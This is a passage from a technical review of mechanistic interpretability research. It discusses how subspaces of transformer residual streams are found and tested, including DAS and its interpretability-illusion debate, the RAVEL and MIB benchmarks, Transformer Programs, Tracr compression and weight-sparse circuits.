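Nobody knows the true division of a language model's stream into subspaces, so Huang and Hahn used five pieces of information that other researchers had already located in GPT-2 small. Four come from the indirect-object task, and the fifth comes from a task in which the model has to complete a range of years with a year later than the first. They changed each piece of information in the input and patched one subspace at a time. If a single subspace holds the information, only that patch should have much effect.

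Huang and Hahn measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of it. They regard anything above 0.6 as satisfactory. The adjusted scores in the last row divide each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions or by its variance.

| Information | NDM | Clustered SAE features | Random subspaces |
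|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| The repeated name itself, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Last two digits of the first year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Average of the five | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Average including adjusted scores | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

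NDM's lead over clustered SAE features comes almost entirely from adjusting the scores for subspace size. Per dimension, NDM averages 0.71 and the clusters average 0.42. Without the adjustment, the two methods are level on average, and NDM does worse on both tests in layer 8. The adjustment is reasonable, since patching a large subspace can have a large effect even if that subspace has no special role. NDM is therefore better at finding subspaces that matter a lot for their size, but these tests give little reason to think it is better at collecting a whole variable in one place. Huang and Hahn also chose NDM's settings by its results on these tests, which favours it somewhat.

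To find out what the subspaces hold, the researchers collected about a million activations and searched for ones that point in nearly the same direction within a given subspace. For one occurrence of the token "a", the matches in one subspace were all other occurrences of "a". In a second subspace, the matches also followed the word "under". In a third, they were also near position 118 in the text, and in a fourth they came from texts about licences and permission. These four subspaces kept the same roles for other tokens. Some other subspaces changed meaning when a particular pattern occurred in the text, so meaning was stable for much of the stream but not all of it.

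Huang and Hahn also looked for separate subspaces for remembered facts and facts stated in the prompt. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has a stream width of 1,536, texts containing the statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and, later, a question about which prize Planck won. The model can copy "Literature" or recall "Physics", and it copied about 60% of the time. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name leaves no fact to recall, while replacing only the first leaves no answer to copy, because the statement is then about someone other than Planck.

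One 256-dimensional subspace affected only the remembered answer. When the researchers patched it from the text with two invented names, the model always answered "Literature", as it did when they patched the entire stream. When they patched it from the text with one invented name, the model gave the remembered answer, "Physics", no more often than before. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying. Gemma-2-2B showed a similar separation, while the subspaces from the comparison methods typically affected both answers.

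This is better evidence of non-interference than the concentration scores, because it shows that one kind of information can change without disturbing the other. But it covers only two kinds of information. Researchers also haven't traced the components that produce either answer in these models, so we don't know whether the subspaces carry the facts themselves or something that decides which fact to use. When Huang and Hahn inspected the 256-dimensional subspace, it seemed to encode knowledge about the name at the current position.

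NDM's subspaces are still coarse. Each started with at least 32 dimensions, so GPT-2 small has room for at most 24 subspaces. A variable with only a few possible values, such as whether a text is positive or negative, would have to share a subspace with others. Huang and Hahn could not interpret some of the smaller subspaces, and they suggest that requiring subspaces to be orthogonal may be part of the reason. If two of the model's variables overlap slightly, no orthogonal division can separate them completely.

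NDM also divides each layer separately, so it doesn't show which subspace in layer 8 continues one from layer 4. Huang and Hahn propose using the weights to trace which heads read from and write to each subspace, which would give connections that hold for every input. This tracing would also test whether access to each subspace is limited. NDM doesn't use the weights, so it could return the same division whether two heads write to a subspace or a hundred do.

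### A theorem about linear readers

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that a transformer's architecture makes stable subspaces necessary. Their theorem concerns any feature that occurs in more than one context and that a later component can read linearly. The component applies a fixed matrix W, which is either the unembedding or a head's combined value and output matrix. A feature f counts as linearly readable if some fixed vector φ satisfies

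φᵀ W h(c) = g(f(c))

in every context c. Here h(c) is the stream vector, f(c) is the feature's value, and g converts that value to a number. According to the theorem, everything in h(c) that is relevant to the feature then lies in a subspace S_f that is the same in every context. The proof has four steps:

1. Let w = Wᵀφ. The reading is w · h(c), and w doesn't depend on the context.
2. If the feature has the same value in two contexts, the readings are equal, so the two stream vectors can differ only in directions at right angles to w.
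3. Split each stream vector into h_f(c) + η(c), where η(c) is at right angles to w and h_f(c) accounts for the whole reading.
4. Let S_f be the set of all directions that the vectors h_f(c) span.

The conclusion is much weaker than it sounds, because step 3 allows many different splits. If w is (1, 0, 0), we can split (2, 5, 0) into (2, 0, 0) + (0, 5, 0), or leave it whole and set η to zero. Saurez and colleagues call the split unique, which is true only if h_f has to be parallel to w, in which case S_f is just the line along w. Otherwise, S_f could be as large as the entire stream. The theorem therefore establishes only that a fixed reader has a fixed reading direction, which is already part of the definition of a linearly readable feature.

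The theorem hardly restricts the writers. A model could write the same feature value as (2, 5, 0) in one context and (2, −3, 1) in another, and the reader would get 2 both times. The theorem also allows any other component to write along w, as long as the total is correct. Features in superposition usually don't meet this condition exactly, because interference makes the total slightly wrong.

Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features acting through queries and keys may not have invariant subspaces. The inhibition channels in GPT-2 small act through the mover head's queries, so this limitation applies to them.

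Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. They trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 but replaced the linear unembedding with an MLP. In some runs, the model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear reader of the same activations reached only about 20%. A nonlinear reader therefore lets a model store its answer in a form that no single direction reveals. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle that the linear reader could use, even though nothing required it to.

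They also checked whether directions keep their meaning when the wording changes, which the theorem can't guarantee. In LLaMA3-8B, they compared each head's output on a word like "France" with its output on descriptions like "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four sets of categories, the output for the word was closer to the outputs for descriptions of the same thing than to those for descriptions of the others in 86 to 98% of heads. Using only the directions from the names of five countries, the best head matched 83% of the descriptions to the right country. In GPT-2 small, the best head matched 38%, against 20% for guessing. Directions seem to keep their meaning across wordings much better in the larger model, though picking the best head inflates both figures.

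### Splitting the stream by closeness to the prediction

The unembedding reads the stream linearly, and it is the only reader whose job researchers know in advance. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, uses it to divide the stream into four orthogonal parts:

- P is the unembedding direction of the token that the model is about to predict.
- D contains the directions in which the rest of the stream varies most between prompts, up to 12 of them.
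- S contains the directions that vary most after removing P and D.
- F is everything else, usually thousands of dimensions.

Guda calls the first three parts together the "prediction interface". In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, these parts had fewer than 20 effective dimensions on prompts with a one-word answer, regardless of the stream's width. Part of this narrowness may come from the method, which limits the size of D and S in advance. The parts are at right angles only because the method defines each one as what remains after removing the earlier ones, so the right angles are not evidence that the model keeps anything separate.

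Disturbing each part gives evidence about how the model works. Disturbing D changed the output immediately and often changed how the model interpreted the task, while disturbing S changed the output only several tokens later and left that interpretation intact. F has little direct influence on the next token, but Guda found that the model needs it at every step.

This "interface" describes what most directly determines the next token. It doesn't limit access as a software interface would, and it doesn't show which components write there or whether others also read it. Its first direction changes whenever the model predicts a different token, so P is not a fixed location that a researcher could give one meaning. The model also depends on F throughout, so describing only the narrow part would leave out most of what the components exchange.

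### A shared format that many components read

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a method called the Jacobian lens to find the direction that promotes each token. The method starts from the matrix of derivatives describing how a small change in the stream at one layer alters the final stream vector. Averaging this matrix over positions and prompts gives J, and the directions are the rows of W_U J, where W_U is the unembedding matrix.

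There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions overlap and together can span the whole stream. The "workspace" is therefore the set of vectors formed by adding a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights, rather than a separate subspace. At any moment, this content accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the stream, but many different computations use it.

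In one experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, its language and its continent. The same swap made the model answer for China in all three. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The swap failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present along its direction.

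For countries at least, this comes close to stable meaning and substitution. Components that look up capitals and those that look up languages apparently treat the same vector as "China", wherever it came from. The workspace part of the vector also carries most of the meaning, although it accounts for only 6 to 7% of the variance in a concept's usual activation pattern. In a test where the model thought of an item and then named it, swapping the workspace part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

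Other computations use the same information without going through the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

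An experiment on line length gave a similar result. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke its lines at about the right place, although no number appeared in the workspace and swapping the number directions had no effect. When the model was asked how long a line was, the number did appear there, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently has at least two ways of using line length, one of which works without the shared format.

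Processing outside the workspace isn't necessarily encapsulated. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* states that it provides no evidence that the rest of the model's processing consists of encapsulated modules. Continuing the Spanish passage doesn't depend on the direction for "Spanish", but many other components could still read or alter whatever it does depend on.

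## Testing whether a subspace isolates what it carries

A subspace can pass the patching test in distributed alignment search (DAS) even if the model never uses it to carry the information in question.

### How an unused direction can pass

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units, with values

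h = (x, 0, x)

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The first unit, h₁, changes with the input, but nothing reads it, so it is disconnected. The second, h₂, would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 for every input, so it is dormant.

Suppose we patch from a run with input 1 into a run with input −1. The first two units are at (1, 0) in the source and (−1, 0) in the base. If we patch along the direction (1, 1)/√2, the source's value is 1/√2 and the base's is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times the direction:

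(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

This switches on h₂. Since h₃ is still at −1, the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, the same as in the source run. Patching h₃, which really carries the input, also gives 1. A search based only on the output therefore can't distinguish the two directions.

Patching h₁ alone has no effect because nothing reads it, and patching h₂ alone has none because it is 0 in both runs. Patching both sets them to (1, 0), which also has no effect because h₂ stays at 0. So a patch along one line in a plane can have a large effect even though patching the whole plane has none.

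### A direction in GPT-2 small

This is likely to happen in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations are disconnected. This disconnected part still contains most of what the layer reads. In the earlier post *An Interpretability Illusion for Activation Patching of Arbitrary Subspaces*, Lange, Makelov and Nanda (2023) used it to estimate the stream's value along random directions, and the estimates explained 71% of the variance on average. An MLP layer can also write in practically any direction, including directions it doesn't use on a given task. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two components exchanging a signal.

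They tested this on the indirect-object task, where the output of the inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 determines which of the two name positions later mover heads avoid. The layer 8 MLP lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads, and earlier research had found that it contributes little. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the name position among the MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after the MLP. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names.

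They used two measures of success. The fractional logit difference decrease is

1 − (score after the patch) / (score before the patch)

where the score is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. It is 0% if the patch does nothing and above 100% if the model prefers the wrong name on average. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches that make the model prefer the wrong name.

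| What the patch replaces | Logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part three mover heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

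The first three rows match the tiny network. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helps the model choose the correct name, while patching one direction removes nearly half of its preference for that name. Removing the part of the direction that no later component can read eliminates most of this effect. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the effect, because the test sentences used different names, objects and templates from those used to find the direction.

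These results could also mean that the MLP layer contains two real signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think near-exact cancellation is unlikely to be common, but that argument is weaker now that Patrawala and colleagues have found neighbouring layers partly cancelling each other in many models. A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues is more convincing. They ran DAS on an MLP layer with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. They found a direction with an even stronger effect, although a random layer can't have learned to carry name positions.

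The direction in the stream looks genuine, because it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the mover heads' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The stream is also a safer place to search, because everything that earlier components have written at a position passes through it, whereas in the MLP case the real signal bypassed the patched layer. Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the stream after layer 8 that has no effect on any later head's queries, so none is completely disconnected. A direction could still have no effect on the few heads that matter for a task, so searching in the stream reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

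Makelov and colleagues also tested how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, they searched an MLP layer for a direction that, when patched, would make the model give one fact's answer in place of the other's. The directions they found often worked, but they failed when their disconnected part was removed. Each of these patches is equivalent, at the patched token, to a small edit of the layer's weights. This may explain why other researchers have been able to edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

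### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling any of this an illusion. Geiger, who led the work on DAS, also co-authored the later conference version of the paper they criticise.

Wu and colleagues argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction is a bad test, because even h₃ in the tiny network would fail it. Only the part of a direction that lies along (0, 2, 1) affects the output, and for h₃ this part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patched along this shorter vector from input 5 into input 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

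This result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a direction of length 1, and if we rescale the vector to that length, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the discrepancy worse, but here rescaling removes it. But the misleading direction then also passes, because its relevant part lies along the same line. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and looks better than h₃. The test can't separate the two directions in a network with a single output. It may be more informative in a real MLP layer, which has hundreds of output dimensions, but it can't be used to define an illusion.

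They also object that an interchange accuracy of 4.2% means DAS found nothing, since GPT-2 small gets more than 90% of these sentences right. The logit measure can also overstate a patch's effect. A patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer.

This objection would also rule out components known to carry the signal. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on single heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including two inhibition heads known to carry it. Together, those two scored less than 20%. Several components carry the signal, so changing one of them rarely changes the answer. A researcher looking for parts of the mechanism would take seriously a 46.7% drop from a single MLP direction.

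Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about the remembered facts. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

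The remaining dispute is about what counts as a part of the model. If we rotate the axes of the tiny network's hidden layer, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the input, and h₃ looks misleading instead. Lange and colleagues had already conceded that "illusion" is a judgement call. They prefer the original description because, in a real model, it keeps heads and MLP layers separate, and other research suggests that these have different functions. This is reasonable for the name task, but weight decomposition has found mechanisms that span several heads, so component boundaries are not always the right ones.

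Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can work on new sentences without showing what the unpatched model does. Wu and colleagues show that no single check is enough to settle the question and that the evidence from factual recall is weak. The two groups agree about the residual stream. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the best single direction had an interchange accuracy of about 11% before layer 8 and about 70% after it, and most of the gain came from that layer's attention heads.

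### Checking the inhibition channels

Merullo and colleagues used the same two measures to check the inhibition channels they had found in the weights of GPT-2 small. Patching the channels between minimally different sentences gave a logit difference decrease of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%, compared with baseline values of −8% and 0%.

That baseline is the patch of the whole MLP layer, which clearly fails. The misleading direction, with 46.7% and 4.2%, is a harder test, and the channels clearly beat it too, though they do less well than the best direction in the stream. Patching the channels almost eliminates the model's average preference for the correct name, but the model still chooses that name in about two thirds of cases, so other routes probably carry some of the position information.

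The method Merullo and colleagues used to find the channels is at least as reassuring as the scores. DAS can exploit a dormant pathway because it adjusts a direction until the output changes as desired. Merullo and colleagues instead derived the channels from the weights, as directions that an inhibition head writes and a mover head reads, without tuning them to change the answer.

### Changing one attribute and leaving the others alone

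Even a subspace that the model uses may carry more than the researcher thinks. Replacing everything the model has computed about Paris with what it has computed about Tokyo would change the continent from Europe to Asia, but also the language, the country and the time zone. To test for this, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type of entity has at least four attributes, and the 3,552 cities have six.

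Suppose a method proposes a subspace for the continent of a city. The researcher patches it from a text about Tokyo into prompts about Paris and computes two scores:

- Cause is the share of patches after which the target attribute has the source's value. "Paris is in the continent of" should now continue with "Asia".
- Iso is the share after which the other attributes keep their original values. "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French".

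The overall score is the average of Cause and Iso. A patch that does nothing would score about 50%, because its Cause would be near zero and its Iso 100%. The table shows the results for Llama2-7B, using the best layer for each method. The first column tests entities held out of training, and the second tests new prompt wordings.

| What the patch replaces | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
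| The whole stream vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Subspace from a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected coordinates | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Selected coordinates, trained on both scores | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS subspace, trained on both scores | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Most of these methods isolated nothing when judged against 50%. Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause, and its subspaces scored only slightly better than leaving the model alone. Training for both Cause and Iso helped most, and the resulting subspaces could have only about 4% of the stream's dimensions. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. The sparse autoencoder was at a disadvantage because its reconstruction errors alter the vector even where the researcher changes nothing.

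Some attributes were much easier to separate than others. Patching the continent subspace found by ordinary DAS also changed the time zone 62% of the time, and training for both scores mostly fixed this. Language could be separated from continent but not from country, and latitude could not be separated from longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, so the cause probably lies in the model rather than in one method's training.

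A low Iso score can occur even when two attributes are stored separately. If a program works out the language from the country, then changing the country should also change the language. RAVEL can't distinguish this from two attributes that share dimensions. Such a dependency is a less plausible explanation for latitude and longitude, because neither determines the other.

Isolation also depends on the layer. For the country subspace, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score peaked. Huang and colleagues looked only at the last token of each entity's name, so they could have missed attributes spread over several tokens.

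### Newer comparisons

Those results come from one 2023 model and an early autoencoder with only 16,384 entries. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, and its tasks include the indirect-object task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. GPT-2 small gets only 6% of the simple multiple-choice questions right, while the other three get at least 92%, so including them lets the benchmark test behaviours that GPT-2 small doesn't have.

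In one part of the benchmark, each method must locate a variable from a proposed algorithm. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the variable might be a pointer to the position of the correct option. Patching in its value from another question should change the answer as the algorithm predicts. The final scores come from private test data to discourage overfitting. For the indirect-object task, these data contain names that don't appear in the public data.

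DAS again did best, and SAE features did no better than the coordinates of the hidden vector, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons. This is a poor result for SAEs, because there is little reason to expect a variable to align with the stream's coordinates. However, the comparison favours DAS, which is trained on the same kind of patch that the benchmark scores. Researchers train an SAE without reference to the variable and can only choose among its features afterwards.

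Other unsupervised methods may depend less on knowing the variable in advance. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space of activations into regions and describes the local geometry of each, instead of using one set of directions everywhere. On the benchmark's multiple-choice task and on RAVEL's city attributes, this method consistently beat the unsupervised alternatives and was often competitive with the supervised ones. If a direction's meaning changes from region to region, though, a researcher has to know which region an activation is in before interpreting the direction.

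The results of causal tests may also depend on which SAEs researchers test. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features that respond to a single token, in six language models and three families of SAE. Deleting such a feature lowered the logit of its token across all of them. But the same token's feature could be necessary in one family and locally redundant in another, even on the same model. An SAE's features depend partly on how researchers trained it, so a causal test of one SAE is weak evidence about another.

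*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. Entrants to the track on variables submitted a trained map that converts a hidden vector into new coordinates, a second map that converts it back, and a list of the coordinates that hold the variable. The best entry extended DAS with a small nonlinear network and outperformed the original. This could be because models store some variables nonlinearly, but a more flexible map can also do well when they don't.

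### Why flexible maps prove too little

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. With such maps, a perfect patching score is not evidence of how the network works.

The network that compares two pairs of objects shows roughly how this can happen. DAS rejected the hypothesis that it stores the identity of the first object. If we instead allow any map, and every input has a different hidden vector, the map could identify the whole input from the vector and look up its first object. After the swap, the second map could return whichever hidden vector makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The maps' own computation would then produce a perfect score, and the rejected hypothesis would look as good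 as the correct one.

Restricting the search to linear subspaces allows a hypothesis to fail. A single direction in GPT-2 small's stream has only 767 adjustable numbers and a 64-dimensional subspace has about 45,000, whereas a nonlinear map has no such natural limit. The linear swap only copies part of one vector into another, so it can't look up an answer as the flexible map did. Heads and neurons can also read linear subspaces directly, but they may be unable to access information that only a complicated map can extract.

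Linearity doesn't guarantee that a subspace is genuine. The misleading direction in GPT-2 small's MLP layer was linear, and DAS can find linear subspaces in untrained networks if their layers are wide enough. Searching only for linear subspaces can also miss real variables, such as the answers that Saurez and colleagues' division models sometimes stored in a nonlinear form.

Sutter and colleagues conclude that we have no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. This is a serious problem for the competition's winning method, because private test data can rule out memorisation but can't show whether the model or the map computed the variable. A useful control would be to test the same map on a false hypothesis or an untrained model. If it scores nearly as well there, its success on the real task is little evidence that the model computed the variable.

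### What the tests cover

Each of these tests covers only some of the four requirements for an interface.

| Test | Requirement it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Patching a subspace, or RAVEL's Cause score | Substitution of one value for another | Whether one component could replace another |
| RAVEL's Iso score | Non-interference between attributes of one entity | Interference from everything else in the stream |
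| Repeating a patch with new entities and wordings | Stable meaning | Contexts unlike the test data |
| Removing the part of a direction that known readers ignore | A little of limited access | Readers and writers nobody has identified |

The Iso score also measures interference in only one direction, which is whether changing the continent disturbs the language. To test whether changing the language disturbs the continent, a researcher has to patch the language's subspace as well.

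Of the requirements, these tests cover limited access least. A successful patch in GPT-2 small's stream after layer 8 could work through the three mover heads alone or through any of the 36 heads in the remaining layers, and we couldn't tell which from the scores. Merullo and colleagues came closer to testing it because they used the weights to identify a specific writer and reader for each channel, though not all the writers and readers.

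## Training models to keep subspaces separate

Researchers can also build separation into a model instead of looking for it after training. The strictest designs let a component read only the variables declared as its inputs. These designs guarantee separation, but nobody has made them work in a large language model. Looser designs penalize overlap during training, limit which parts of the model certain texts can change, or give the residual stream more dimensions.

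### Named variables with one writer each

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained transformers that convert exactly into Python code. The stream of such a model is a list of named variables, each with its own block of k dimensions. A variable has k possible values, and the model stores the third value as a 1 in the third place of the block and 0 everywhere else. Two rules keep the blocks apart:

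- A component reads whole variables. Each of its inputs has a gate, a list of zeros with a single 1, which selects one variable and ignores the others.
- A component writes only to a new block of its own. The model appends this block to the stream and adds nothing to the existing ones.

A model with L layers and H heads per layer has (2 + L × H) × k dimensions, where the 2 is for the token and position variables.

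The simplest example is a model that performs a kind of induction. Given "a1b2b2a", it has to output 1, the number that followed the first "a". It got every test example right. The model has two heads in successive layers and k = 10, so its stream holds four variables in 40 dimensions. The first head records the previous token, and the second, an induction head, uses that record as its key. This link is visible in the second head's code, whereas in GPT-2 small, researchers needed weight analysis and ablations to connect head 4.11 to the induction heads.

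Each head must attend to exactly one position, because an average of two values would not be one of the k allowed values. Each head also has a table that maps every query value to the one key value it accepts, and the conversion to Python turns this table into a series of if-statements.

Transformer Programs fully meet three of the four requirements. Access is limited because the gates list every reader and each variable has one writer. A new variable can't disturb an old one, and a programmer can replace a head with any function that returns the same values. The fourth requirement, stable meaning, is less certain because the code for each value is fixed but training determines what the value stands for. In a program that labels names in news text, one value of a word variable covered "at", "In", "Saturday" and "match".

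The gates and tables are hard to train because gradient descent works by small adjustments, and a gate can't select a slightly different variable. Friedman and colleagues therefore assign a probability to every option and train with smoothed samples from these probabilities. They gradually reduce the smoothing and finally select the most probable option.

This worked well on small problems. On inputs of up to 8 or 16 tokens, the programs scored above 99% on five of seven algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and reversing a string, but only 76% on ordering tokens by frequency. On labelling names in news text, the best program scored 76.1 on F1, a standard accuracy measure, compared with 70.5 for the best standard transformer. With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, the programs fell behind standard transformers, and in the hardest setting the accuracy gap was more than 50%. The main problem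 seems to be training, which for many tasks failed to find a perfect program that the researchers could write by hand.

The programs can also be hard to follow. A person can write a program that sorts a sequence with two layers and one head, but the best learned program used three layers with eight heads each. In a smaller sorting program of about 300 lines, one head attends to a 1 from positions near the start of the sequence and to a 4 from later positions. A reader can trace exactly where this information goes but may not see why the program uses it.

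Separate blocks also take up a lot of space. At k = 32, the size used for news text, the outputs of 144 heads, the number in GPT-2 small, would fill 4,608 dimensions, six times the width of its stream. Each output could take only one of 32 values, or 5 bits, while a head in GPT-2 small writes a combination of 64 numbers. A variable that could hold any token in GPT-2's vocabulary would need about 50,000 dimensions by itself.

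### What compression does to a compiled program

The idea of reserved subspaces came from Tracr, the compiler that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used in their patching experiments. A person writes a Tracr program by hand, so the model doesn't have to learn it in training. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) also used the compiler to study how a residual stream with reserved subspaces changes when compressed into fewer dimensions.

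One of their programs computes, at every position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled model has a 14-dimensional stream, with 12 dimensions for the inputs, one for whether the current token is "x" and one for the result. To compress it, they trained a matrix W that maps the 14 dimensions to fewer. Components write through W and read through its transpose, so a component reading a vector v gets WᵀWv instead. They kept the components' weights fixed and penalised differences from the original model in the final output and after every layer.

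Six dimensions were enough for the program to work about as well as before. With eight dimensions, the variables needed for the calculation mostly stayed in separate dimensions, while W dropped the inputs for irrelevant tokens. Position variables, only one of which is active at a time, shared dimensions, as in the simpler toy models of superposition.

Compression changed a sorting program more. The compressed model gave almost perfect answers, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the compiled model's. The compiled model marks each number's target position with a 1 in one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed model seems to store the position as a quantity along a single direction. Training therefore changed the variable's format despite a penalty for doing so, and the compiler's description of that variable was no longer correct.

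*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a later collection of 86 compiled programs that addresses this problem. Its developers trained the final models so that patching a variable in them has the same effect as changing it in the original program. This training still requires a program to compare the model with. Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model with Tracr.

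### Later attempts to learn programs

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) kept the separate blocks but changed the training method and made attention more flexible. The resulting programs are often much shorter. For classifying questions by type, the number of active rules fell from 5,520 to 827, while accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 83.6%. On a counting task, the paper reports that accuracy rose from 67% to 92%. But Friedman and colleagues had reported 98% for the original method on that task, so much of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

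The new method doesn't solve the scaling problem. A model trained with it reversed strings almost perfectly with eight symbols and a maximum length of eight, but doubling both lowered accuracy to 59%. Lai-Dang and colleagues describe scaling to larger models and tasks as an open challenge.

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and makes every variable a single number. An attention head copies one number from one position, and each small MLP reads two numbers and appends a third. With so few inputs, an automatic search can usually find the formula an MLP computes, such as 2a + b. The result is again a Python program, but Zhang and colleagues tested the design only on algorithmic tasks.

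For such tasks, imposing the structure may be unnecessary. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts programs from trained transformers, in the same small language that Tracr compiles. It found that models able to handle longer inputs than those in training often implement readable programs. Each model had learned only one synthetic task, and the paper leaves open whether language models contain similar programs for their many subtasks.

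### Setting most weights to zero

A less restrictive approach leaves the stream shared but gives each component only a few connections to it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. After every training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all weights in use and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at various points to be nonzero.

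Sparse weight matrices give the residual stream natural axes, because rotating the stream would make those matrices dense. A single coordinate of the stream, which Gao and colleagues call a residual channel, can therefore have its own meaning.

They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. One task is to decide whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons, channels and connections, that still performs well. The search selects which parts to keep by minimising both the error and the size of the circuit, and fixes everything else at its average value over the training text.

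Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Ablating only the few parts in a circuit sharply reduced performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The two neurons and the head's two channels have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the model. In a dense model with a stream width of 2,048, four such parts would have 16,384 connections. Other components can still access these parts, but a researcher could check all 41 connections by hand.

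Such a check is already difficult for slightly harder tasks. To close a list with the right number of brackets, a model averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text and stores the result in one residual channel. Later, an attention head tests whether this value is high enough to indicate a nested list. The main parts have 283 connections, and the parts that the researchers left out of their description add 1,217.

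The bracket channel also lacks a stable meaning, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would close a long nested list with too few brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make it add one too many. Predicting errors on new inputs is good evidence that they understand the circuit. But the same value in the channel can stand for different depths, so another component couldn't rely on it without knowing the length of the text.

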